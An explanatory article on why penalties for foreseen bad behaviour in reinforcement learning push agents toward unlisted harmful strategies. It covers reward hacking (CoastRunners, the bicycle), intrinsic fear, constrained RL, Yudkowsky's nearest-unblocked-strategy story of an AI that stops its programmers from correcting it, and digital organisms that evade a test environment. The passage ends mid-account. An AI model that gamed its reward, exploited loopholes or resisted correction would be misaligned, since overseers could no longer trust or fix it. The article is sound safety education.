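# When a reward penalises only foreseen bad behaviour: how agents find unsafe alternatives

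## Rewards, penalties and the gap between what is measured and what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The method has produced game-playing programs and robot controllers, and it now shapes much of how chatbots and coding assistants behave. The obvious way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to subtract reward whenever it happens, but this covers only the dangers the designer has thought of. How the agent handles other dangers depends on the rest of the reward and how well it matches what the designer wants.

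### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, and the state is the situation it faces at a given moment, here the room's temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and a sensible one here is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The physics of the room determines how fast it warms or cools, and the agent can influence the temperature but cannot change the physics.

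At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish) the training algorithm makes choices that led to more reward more likely. What it tries to raise is the return, the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point received ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point received now. Because most environments involve chance, algorithms compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

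Training ranks policies only by their total discounted reward. How a policy earns that reward doesn't affect its rank, and the timing matters only because of the discount. An agent can therefore learn to accept a loss now, including a penalty, in exchange for a larger gain later.

The owner of the thermostat cares about the gas bill, the noise at night and the life of the heater as well as the temperature. A score that expressed everything the owner cares about would be the true reward, but usually nobody writes it down. The agent instead trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true one. Here the proxy reward is the +1 for being near 70°F. Suppose that switching the heater on and off every few seconds holds the temperature very steady but ruins the heater within a winter. An agent that did this would still receive +1 at every step.

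### What a penalty adds

Once the designer has noticed the rapid switching, the natural response is to charge for it. In general form, the penalised reward is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ·1[(s,a) is listed]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and R is the original reward. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A behaviour is "listed" if some penalty names or detects it. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for each occurrence. For the thermostat, the list might have one entry, "switches the heater within a minute of the last switch", and the state would then have to include the time since the last switch. R′ is a shaped reward, which is a reward to which a designer has added terms to guide behaviour or speed up learning.

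Adding up over an episode gives

J′(π) = J(π) − λ·N(π)

where N(π) is the expected number of listed steps under the policy, discounted in the same way as the rewards. From this it is easy to see what λ does. Take an episode of 100 steps without discounting, and suppose that rapid switching earns 95 points with 40 listed steps while patient switching earns 80 points with none. The rapid policy is now worth 95 − 40λ. At λ = 0.1 that comes to 91, and rapid switching is still the better policy; the agent simply pays. At λ = 1 it comes to 55 and the patient policy wins. The changeover is at λ = 0.375.

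So λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each rapid switch. It can also be too high. If any use of the heater carries some risk of an accidental rapid switch, a large enough λ makes it best to leave the heater off and let the room go cold.

Changing λ also does not affect the return of a policy with N(π) = 0. If some other way of running the heater is harmful but missing from the list, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 does nothing to discourage it.

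Even for behaviour that is on the list, a penalty is an awkward way to express a prohibition. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning researchers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A coefficient like λ sets how much a violation counts against task performance, not how many violations are allowed, so a designer who can tolerate five rapid switches a night cannot specify that limit directly. Its effect also depends on the units of the reward, so doubling R halves the relative weight of the same λ. In practice, people find a workable value by trial and error, and each trial takes a full training run. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, where the goal was to remove half of a neural network's parameters, the search took seven runs.

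Sometimes no penalty weight gives the intended answer. Their smallest example asks for the x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x below some limit ε. The right answer is the point where sin x just reaches the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimising cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty weight. For every c below 1, the best x is π/2, which ignores the limit. For every c above 1, the best x is 0, which makes no progress on the task. At c = 1, these two extremes tie for best.

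They make an exception for soft preferences, where trading one thing against another is the point. They worry about cases such as a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, it may end up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that nobody specified. This is a good argument for stating limits as hard limits, but it applies only to requirements that somebody has already stated. A hard limit on rapid switching would hold the agent to that limit without restricting any behaviour that nobody had listed.

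### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the problem with proxies well before machine learning researchers did. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one reason to lift its direct limits on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the growth of money.

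Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for "broad" money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself. Banks that were now free to compete bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back into a bank. Such loans increase the measure without any new spending. The relationship held for narrow money, which the Bank was watching less closely. Goodhart noticed that such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

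In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His own 1997 paraphrase dropped the "tend to". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from writing on audit and accountability in the 1990s.

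Goodhart's law is an observation rather than a strict law, and it doesn't predict how much optimisation pressure a measure can withstand or how badly it will fail. Many proxies remain accurate enough to be useful. But reinforcement learning applies a great deal of pressure, since the whole procedure is a search for whatever raises the reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers or bypasses the true reward. Definitions in the literature differ mostly in wording. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes it as maximising the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as an agent doing well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues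 (2022), gave the first formal definition, based on whether any improvement on the proxy could lower the true reward. A loophole is a particular gap between the proxy and the true reward that an agent can exploit.

An agent that hacks its reward has got better at the task it was given, but the task was the wrong one. Lambert contrasts this with overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then does poorly on new examples of the same task. Because a reward-hacking agent is improving at its given task, the problem is hard to spot from the training curve. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, proxy and true reward rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so a designer who checked during the first phase would have found nothing wrong.

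The standard example dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

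The proxy here was the game's score, and the true reward was something like winning the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which gives points along the way to make a task easier to learn. It notes that these points changed which policy was best. It adds that a weaker learning algorithm might never have found such a solution, so a slight error in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve.

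A careful designer would list fires and collisions among the behaviours to penalise. But the boat's high score came from three targets that kept reappearing, and a boat that circled the lagoon without crashing or catching fire would have collected those points without triggering either penalty. Large enough penalties might still have sent the boat back to the race if circling without a crash was too hard to learn. OpenAI also saw a danger in carrying what an agent has learned about penalties from one setting to another. An agent that had learned from many racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty might wrongly treat it as minor where the stakes are higher.

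### How the same scheme applies to language models

With a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the model's entire answer. The whole answer receives one score, so there is normally no discounting. The score can come from a test, such as a program that checks the result of a maths problem or runs the model's code against a set of cases. It can also come from a reward model, which developers have trained on human preferences to score outputs, or from a judge, a language model that grades outputs during training. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares answers with one another. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 answers to each question,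 and the algorithm took each answer's score, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, and the scores become about +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training then makes answers with a positive number more likely and answers with a negative number less likely.

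Training compares programs only by their scores, so it equally reinforces a program that solves the problem and one that merely prints the outputs the test expects, if both pass. Each kind of grader leaves its own gap. Wang and colleagues point out that tests, which many people consider safe from reward hacking, typically check only the final answer and not the steps that led to it, while a judge's blind spots carry over to the model being trained. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited through reward hacking in large-scale training. They did need preference-based rewards for general questions, but used them only in the last 400 of a stage's 1,700 steps.

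Developers routinely add extra terms to the reward in this kind of training too. When DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, the same team added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance. Many developers also subtract a term for how far the model has drifted from its starting point, which Lambert writes as r = r_θ − λ·r_reg. This has the same form as the penalised reward above, but it penalises change in general and so needs no list of bad behaviours. A penalty for listed behaviour is also subtracted from an answer's score before the algorithm compares the answers in the group.

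A designer can take any of these rewards, list the behaviours to fear, and give each one a penalty weight λ. Suppose the designer lists them carefully, the detectors work, and every λ is large enough that no listed behaviour increases the agent's total reward. What does the agent do instead?

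## How a danger penalty is built and what it can detect

Working detectors and a large enough λ are strong assumptions. Designers have to build the detector, often by training a second model to recognise danger, and choose the weight λ. Researchers have methods for both. An older result describes extra reward terms that leave the agent's goal unchanged. It is a useful starting point because a danger penalty has to change that goal.

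### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often add a shaping term because the original reward comes too rarely to learn from. An agent that receives a single point at the exit of a maze may wander for a very long time before it receives anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which terms a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add

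F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. In the maze, Φ could be minus the distance to the exit. Leaving discounting aside, the agent then gains a little for each step closer and loses the same amount for each step back.

To see why this is harmless, add up the term over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third contributes γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). The positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next, and the whole sum collapses (mathematicians say it telescopes) to

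Σ γᵗF(sₜ,sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum no longer depends on the route the agent takes between the first and last states. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, which the agent does not choose. The remaining term is γᵀΦ(s_T), and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains when it can be ignored. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task that ends, designers usually set Φ to zero at every final state. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking does not change. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) add that the gap in return between any policy and the best one also stays the same, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

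Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from one that only rescales the reward. Many of the terms that designers add in practice are of these other kinds. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards, some of which penalise an agent for stagnating, carry no such guarantee. Even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which policy is best.

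### The bicycle

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case of a shaping term going wrong. The agent had to learn to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle with only a punishment for falling over as feedback. It received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing, and at each moment it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Balancing suits a penalty very well because a fall is easy to detect and staying upright is the whole goal.

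At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 result, illustrates this with a small numerical example. The bicycle moves along a short row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point, and enough repetitions will outscore any trip to the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in Φ, and Φ rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a move back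 loses 4 points and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the same mistake with a current algorithm. Their agent had to cross a 9×9 grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava, and could see only a small area around itself. None of 20 runs learned the task when the agent received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no deduction for moving away. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn the agent about 2 points of discounted bonus, roughly what it would get for reaching the goal. When they put the same distance measure into the potential form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

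### Why a danger penalty is different

The fix for the circling was to deduct as many points for riding away as the agent gained by riding closer. Balancing a danger penalty this way would defeat its purpose. Suppose a designer gives dangerous states a potential of −10 and all others 0, again without discounting. The agent loses 10 points on entering a dangerous area and gets them back on leaving, so a trip through danger has no net effect on its score. If the best policy under the written reward went through that area before, it still does. The designer wants the penalty to make some other policy the best one, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues cannot apply to it. The agent does not get back the points it loses through the term −λ·N(π) in the penalised reward.

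If the danger ends the episode, the potential form works even less well. Final states must have a potential of zero, so when ordinary states have negative potentials, stepping into the lava earns a bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, halfway across the grid, stepping into lava earned about +0.5 of shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a full episode the shaping rewards cancel out, and dying is never the best policy. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23 percent without shaping. Lowering the potential of the squares beside the lava did not help, and the figure was then 56 percent.

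### Intrinsic fear

A danger penalty therefore has to change the objective, and it also needs a trigger. A simple rule was enough for the thermostat. In a video game or on a road, a designer can usually recognise a catastrophe once it has happened but would struggle to describe every situation that leads to one. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) trained a second model to recognise those situations.

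A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from a store of past experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid an accident, examples of that accident become rare in the store, so the network forgets that it was bad and the agent eventually has it again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty is recorded with those examples and disappears from the store when they do.

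Their method, intrinsic fear, works as follows:

1. The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes. In the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm copies the last few states before it into a "danger" buffer. The number of states is the fear radius, k. Earlier states from the episode go into a "safe" buffer. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all of it counts as danger.
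3. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, serves as an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within k steps.
4. The Q-network then trains towards the target y = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λ·F(s′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. Without the last term this is ordinary Q-learning, with the discount factor left out as in the paper. If the episode ends, the target is r − λ.

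Because the danger buffer keeps its examples, the fear model continues to train on old accidents long after the Q-network's replay buffer has discarded them. The penalty's weight, λ, starts at zero and rises to its full value early in training. With λ = 0.5, moving to a state that the fear model scores at 0.4 lowers the Q-network's training target by 0.2.

Subtracting fear changes the reward, so the agent might get worse at its task, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that the best policy under the original reward is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. The best policy under the new reward then earns at most λε less of the original reward, on average, than the old best policy. The fear term lowers the old best policy's average score by at most λε, so the new best policy must score at least that well under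 the new reward. Removing the fear term can only raise the new policy's score.

The agent can lose at most 0.005 per step when λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. Raising λ to 40, the value used on one toy problem, raises that limit to 0.4 out of a possible 1, so the bound is reassuring only if the best policy rarely goes near danger. That is a fair assumption in many games, since a dead player scores no points.

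In this theorem, the "best" policy is the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose that policy is harmful in a way nobody has listed and never comes near a recognised catastrophe. Then ε is 0, and the fear term subtracts nothing from its score. The fear term can only lower the other policies' scores or leave them unchanged, so the harmful policy is still the best.

### Results on toy tasks and Atari games

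Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the forgetting. A player on a hill gets more reward the higher it is, but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but then began always moving uphill and fell off, and it kept relapsing in this way. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

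The radius mattered a lot in Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In early trials with a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others had many accidents. On the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before an accident, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. They also tried simply replaying catastrophes to the Q-network more often, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

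On three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than ordinary DQNs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, a game about shooting fish under water, it scored much higher but died about as often as the ordinary agent. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a strategy in which the points gained outweighed the extra deaths, much as the thermostat at λ = 0.1 kept switching rapidly despite the penalty.

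### What the fear model can recognise

A player in Seaquest can die by hitting a fish or by running out of oxygen. Lipton and colleagues covered both dangers because the player loses a life either way. If a designer had thought only of the fish, moments when the oxygen was nearly gone would go into the safe buffer with the label 0, unless a fish happened to strike soon afterwards. The fear model's training data would then label the overlooked danger as safe, rather than just omit it.

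Listing both causes of death would still not produce a warning before the first drowning, unless low oxygen happened to resemble an approaching fish in the features the network uses. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the harm from the fear model's mistakes, and the bound shrinks as the model trains on more examples. But they measure mistakes against a perfect detector of the catastrophes already on the list, and they average them over the states the agent visits. An appendix adds a term to the bound for how much those states change between updates of the fear model. The change is large when the agent discovers a very different strategy, which is when a designer would most like the warnings to be reliable.

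The method also needs accidents to learn from, which is tolerable in a video game but expensive with a real robot. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach agents to avoid danger before they had accidents. They recorded 38 short sequences of an agent approaching a fatal spot and 38 harmless ones, and trained a network with a built-in memory to tell them apart. While the agent trained, the network compared the agent's last three views with what it had stored, and the agent received a negative reward if the network's danger score passed a threshold. They tested this on agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where a fatal move ends the episode with no penalty.

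| Training method | Average episode length (maximum 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

At the two lower thresholds the agents survived longer than with PPO alone, so a few dozen examples taught them some avoidance, but hardly any reached the goal. An offline method that had access to a ready-made optimal policy averaged 0.77 on the same task. A low threshold penalises anything that resembles the examples, which makes the agent too cautious to explore, while a high one penalises only close copies, so the agent takes more risks.

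The worst result came from an earlier design that compared single images. Its detector's output never fell to zero, so the agent lost a little reward at every step. The fear signal therefore made the fatal move more attractive, because dying quickly ended the episode and kept the total penalty lowest.

### How large the penalty has to be

For the thermostat, λ had to exceed 0.375, but working that out required the scores of both policies. Usually a designer would like a penalty that is big enough whatever the task reward turns out to be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived one for undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than

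min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards the agent can otherwise get in one step. D is the longest average time the task can take, over all starting points and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when the outcome of every action is certain, and 0 when the agent's choices make no difference.

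D accounts for the time that crashing can save. If every step loses a point, an early crash may lose fewer points than a long safe journey, so the penalty must exceed the points lost on the slowest journey. C accounts for how much the careful action reduces the chance of a crash. If the reduction is slight, the penalty must be very large to make the careful action worthwhile.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example with a safe route of two steps and an unsafe state one step away, where each step gives a reward of −1. If the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent's best policy is to go straight into it. With D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives −2, and any reward below that makes the safe route the best. When actions sometimes misfire, C falls and the formula gives a larger penalty. The researchers present this value as the exact dividing line. In the same example, though, a smaller penalty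 calculated without D also produced safe policies when moves went wrong about half the time, so it is better to treat the formula's penalty as large enough, but not necessarily the smallest that works.

D and C are hard to measure in a complicated environment, so the algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state so far and uses the difference as the penalty. On a small grid with a lava square, agents walked into the lava when a fixed penalty was too small and learned more slowly when it was very large. The automatic penalty ended up between these extremes, and it grew when the researchers made the grid more slippery.

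This largely settles the choice of λ in tasks of this type, but somebody still has to write the algorithm's check for whether the next state is unsafe. In the theorem, "safe" means as unlikely as possible to reach the states this check flags.

### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer avoid choosing a penalty size. The designer writes a cost function c(s,a), separate from the reward, and sets a limit d. The task becomes

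maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost under the policy. One well-known algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, tries to keep each update of the policy within the limit. Others, known as Lagrangian methods, go back to a penalty but adjust λ automatically, raising it while the agent is over the limit and lowering it when the agent is under.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend this kind of hard limit, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that the algorithms still break their limits too often in practice. They attribute this to the generous values of d that people tend to choose. They also point out that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward.

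Very often the cost function assigns c = 1 to each listed behaviour and c = 0 to everything else. J_c(π) then equals N(π), the expected number of listed steps. In the thermostat example, rapid switching earned 95 points with 40 listed steps, and patient switching earned 80 with none. Suppose a third policy earns 90, also with none, but damages the heater in a way the designer overlooked. A limit of d = 5 rules out rapid switching but allows the other two, so the solution to the constrained problem is the damaging policy, which earns more than patient switching. Setting d = 0 gives the same result. Under a Lagrangian method, λ would drift towards zero once the agent had settled on this policy, and the designer's record of costs would show perfect compliance.

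## Why blocking one behaviour promotes the next best one

Training selected the policy that damaged the heater because it scored highest among the policies that triggered no penalty. Any penalty can have this effect, because it lowers the score of one behaviour and training then moves to whichever behaviour now scores highest, which may be just as bad.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out this argument in 2015 in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He describes a designer who sees that an agent favours some bad behaviour X and adds a penalty to exclude it. The agent may then choose the behaviour most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

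### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels around an office building, and its proxy reward depends mostly on speed. It has learned four ways to get down a busy corridor. It can drive straight on and hit anyone in the way (A), drive at people so that they jump aside (B), go around them over the computer cables along the wall (C), or slow down near people (D). The table gives made-up scores for each, with a penalty of 50 points for any behaviour on the designer's list.

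| Behaviour | True value | Score, no penalties | Score, A listed | Score, A and B listed | Score, A, B and C listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes people | −400 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: makes people jump aside | −40 | 96 | 96 | 46 | 46 |
| C: drives over cables | −60 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| D: slows near people | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Highest score | | A | B | C | D |

With no penalties, the robot strikes people. Penalising A makes B the best policy, which raises the true reward from −400 to −40, though people still have to jump out of the way. Penalising B as well sends the robot over the cables, which lowers the true reward slightly, from −40 to −60. The robot slows down only once C is also penalised.

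A penalty of less than 4 points on A leaves it the best policy, because it still scores more than B's 96. Any penalty above 4 makes B the best, so a penalty of 5,000 has the same effect as one of 50. But a penalty that is only just large enough may fail later. For example, a 5-point penalty lowers A's score to 95, which is enough while B is available at 96. Once B is penalised too, A becomes the best policy again, because C scores only 90. D becomes the best policy only if the penalties exceed 30 for A, 26 for B and 20 for C, because those are the amounts by which they outscore D.

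The size of the penalty also matters when the listed behaviour is rare. If the penalty is 50 points per strike, a careless robot that strikes someone once in 10,000 trips loses an average of only 0.005 points per trip. If carelessness gains it one point per trip, the penalty must exceed 10,000 points before careful driving scores higher on average.

Suppose that training continues and the robot discovers that setting off the fire alarm empties the corridors. This behaviour, E, has a proxy score of 95 and a true value of −200. E triggers none of the three penalties and scores 25 points more than D, so the robot starts setting off alarms. When the designer wrote the list of penalties, it covered every harmful behaviour the robot had, but the robot learned E later.

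The earlier patches also helped E become the highest-scoring behaviour. If A had been the only behaviour on the list, B would still have scored 96 and E only 95. The robot would have kept making people jump aside, which is bad but much less harmful than repeated false alarms.

### When an incomplete list is enough

The general condition follows from the penalised return, J(π) − λ·N(π). Among the policies that the agent is able to find, a large enough λ rules out those that trigger penalties, and the rest keep their original scores. Some of the rest are safe, and others are harmful in ways that nobody listed. An agent that finds the highest-scoring policy will therefore end up with a safe one only if

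J(best safe policy) > J(best unlisted harmful policy)

where "safe" means acceptable by the true reward and free of penalties. In the example, D has to outscore every harmful behaviour that is missing from the list. It does so after the third patch, 70 to nothing, and fails to once E appears, 70 to 95.

The robot would still choose E if E's true value were −2,000,000 instead of −200, because the comparison doesn't include the amount of harm. The number of gaps in the list doesn't matter either, since one unlisted harmful behaviour is enough to cause harm if it scores above the best safe policy. Driving into walls is harmful and unlisted, but a robot that keeps hitting walls delivers its parcels late and scores badly. The list can omit thousands of such behaviours without causing trouble, which helps to explain why short lists of penalties often work.

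The designer can raise the score of the safe behaviour instead of listing more unsafe ones. A bonus of 30 points for slowing down near people would bring D to 100. With A also on the list, D would then beat B, C and E, even if the designer had not thought of them. *RLVP* (2026), on training agents with penalties that a program can check, recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good behaviour, because an agent learns from a penalty only what not to do. But the bonus is also a proxy. If the robot receives it each time it slows down for someone, it may start looking for crowds, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles.

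A broader penalty can also backfire by covering the safe policy along with the harmful ones. Suppose the designer instead heavily penalises coming within two metres of anyone. This covers A and B, but in a busy corridor it also covers D. If the designer also penalises C and the robot has not yet discovered the fire alarm, its best option is to stay in the depot. If it has, the new rule makes using the alarm to empty the corridors even more attractive.

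*RLVP* reports an extreme case of the stay-at-home result, which it calls the "inaction trap". Training agents on a penalty with no reward for completing the task reduced task success to zero in every run. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so no other policy could score higher.

### Why the next best behaviour is often a close relative

The condition implies only that the best remaining policy wins. The word "nearest" in Yudkowsky's phrase adds the claim that this policy will resemble the blocked one. Behaviour usually needs blocking because it scored well, and similar behaviour is likely to score well for the same reason. For example, the robot's first two behaviours both save time by not slowing down, and both put people at risk as a result. The claim is a good rule of thumb, but driving over cables and setting off alarms can also win, and they have much less in common with striking people.

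Yudkowsky gives the example of an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers penalise that by 100 points. It then turns to cocaine. The programmers penalise all the known drugs, and it starts planning research into a new one. They then penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans to do it instead, and when they rule that out, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

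After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and its behaviour seems fine. It then becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

The period when all seems well corresponds to D in the robot example, and the brain alteration to E. The disaster also requires that the programmers can no longer correct the AI. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might end better if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit its goals, but he would not want to rely on this.

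The argument depends on three conditions. One is that some process is searching for whatever scores well. When one behaviour is blocked, that process may find a similar one that scores well for the same reason. The search doesn't need to involve planning or even an agent; reinforcement learning or evolution is enough.

Another is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who bans the centre can check that none of the other eight is strategically the same. Nobody can list every chemical or trick that would have much the same effect as heroin.

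The remaining condition is that the designer has not managed to state exactly what is valuable. Chess is too complicated for a person to list all the good moves, but the rules define checkmate exactly. A designer can therefore reward winning and leave the moves to the program, without keeping a growing list of banned positions. Patching could still go wrong with a poor chess program. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the designer forbids that, the program may start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

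A single instruction to avoid anything bad would be enough only if the agent fully understood everything people mean by "low-value", and in that case the statement of what is valuable would already be complete. Yudkowsky compares this with the word "poisonous", which covers an extremely complicated set of molecules and is short only because people already have the concept.

Similarly, after a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies. When a rule has an exception, an agent can also arrange for the exception to apply. If the robot may drive fast during an alarm, it has a new reason to set one off. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies this kind of problem under the name "norm avoidance". In some of the test settings, an agent can bring about the situation that cancels a norm.

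### Digital organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria in which two patches failed. He used Avida, a program in which short pieces of code, called "digital organisms", copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. The organisms receive numbers, and those that process the numbers in useful ways run faster and so reproduce faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from evolving faster reproduction.

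He had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Deletion is harsher than any finite penalty. It worked for a while, but then the organisms started reproducing faster again.

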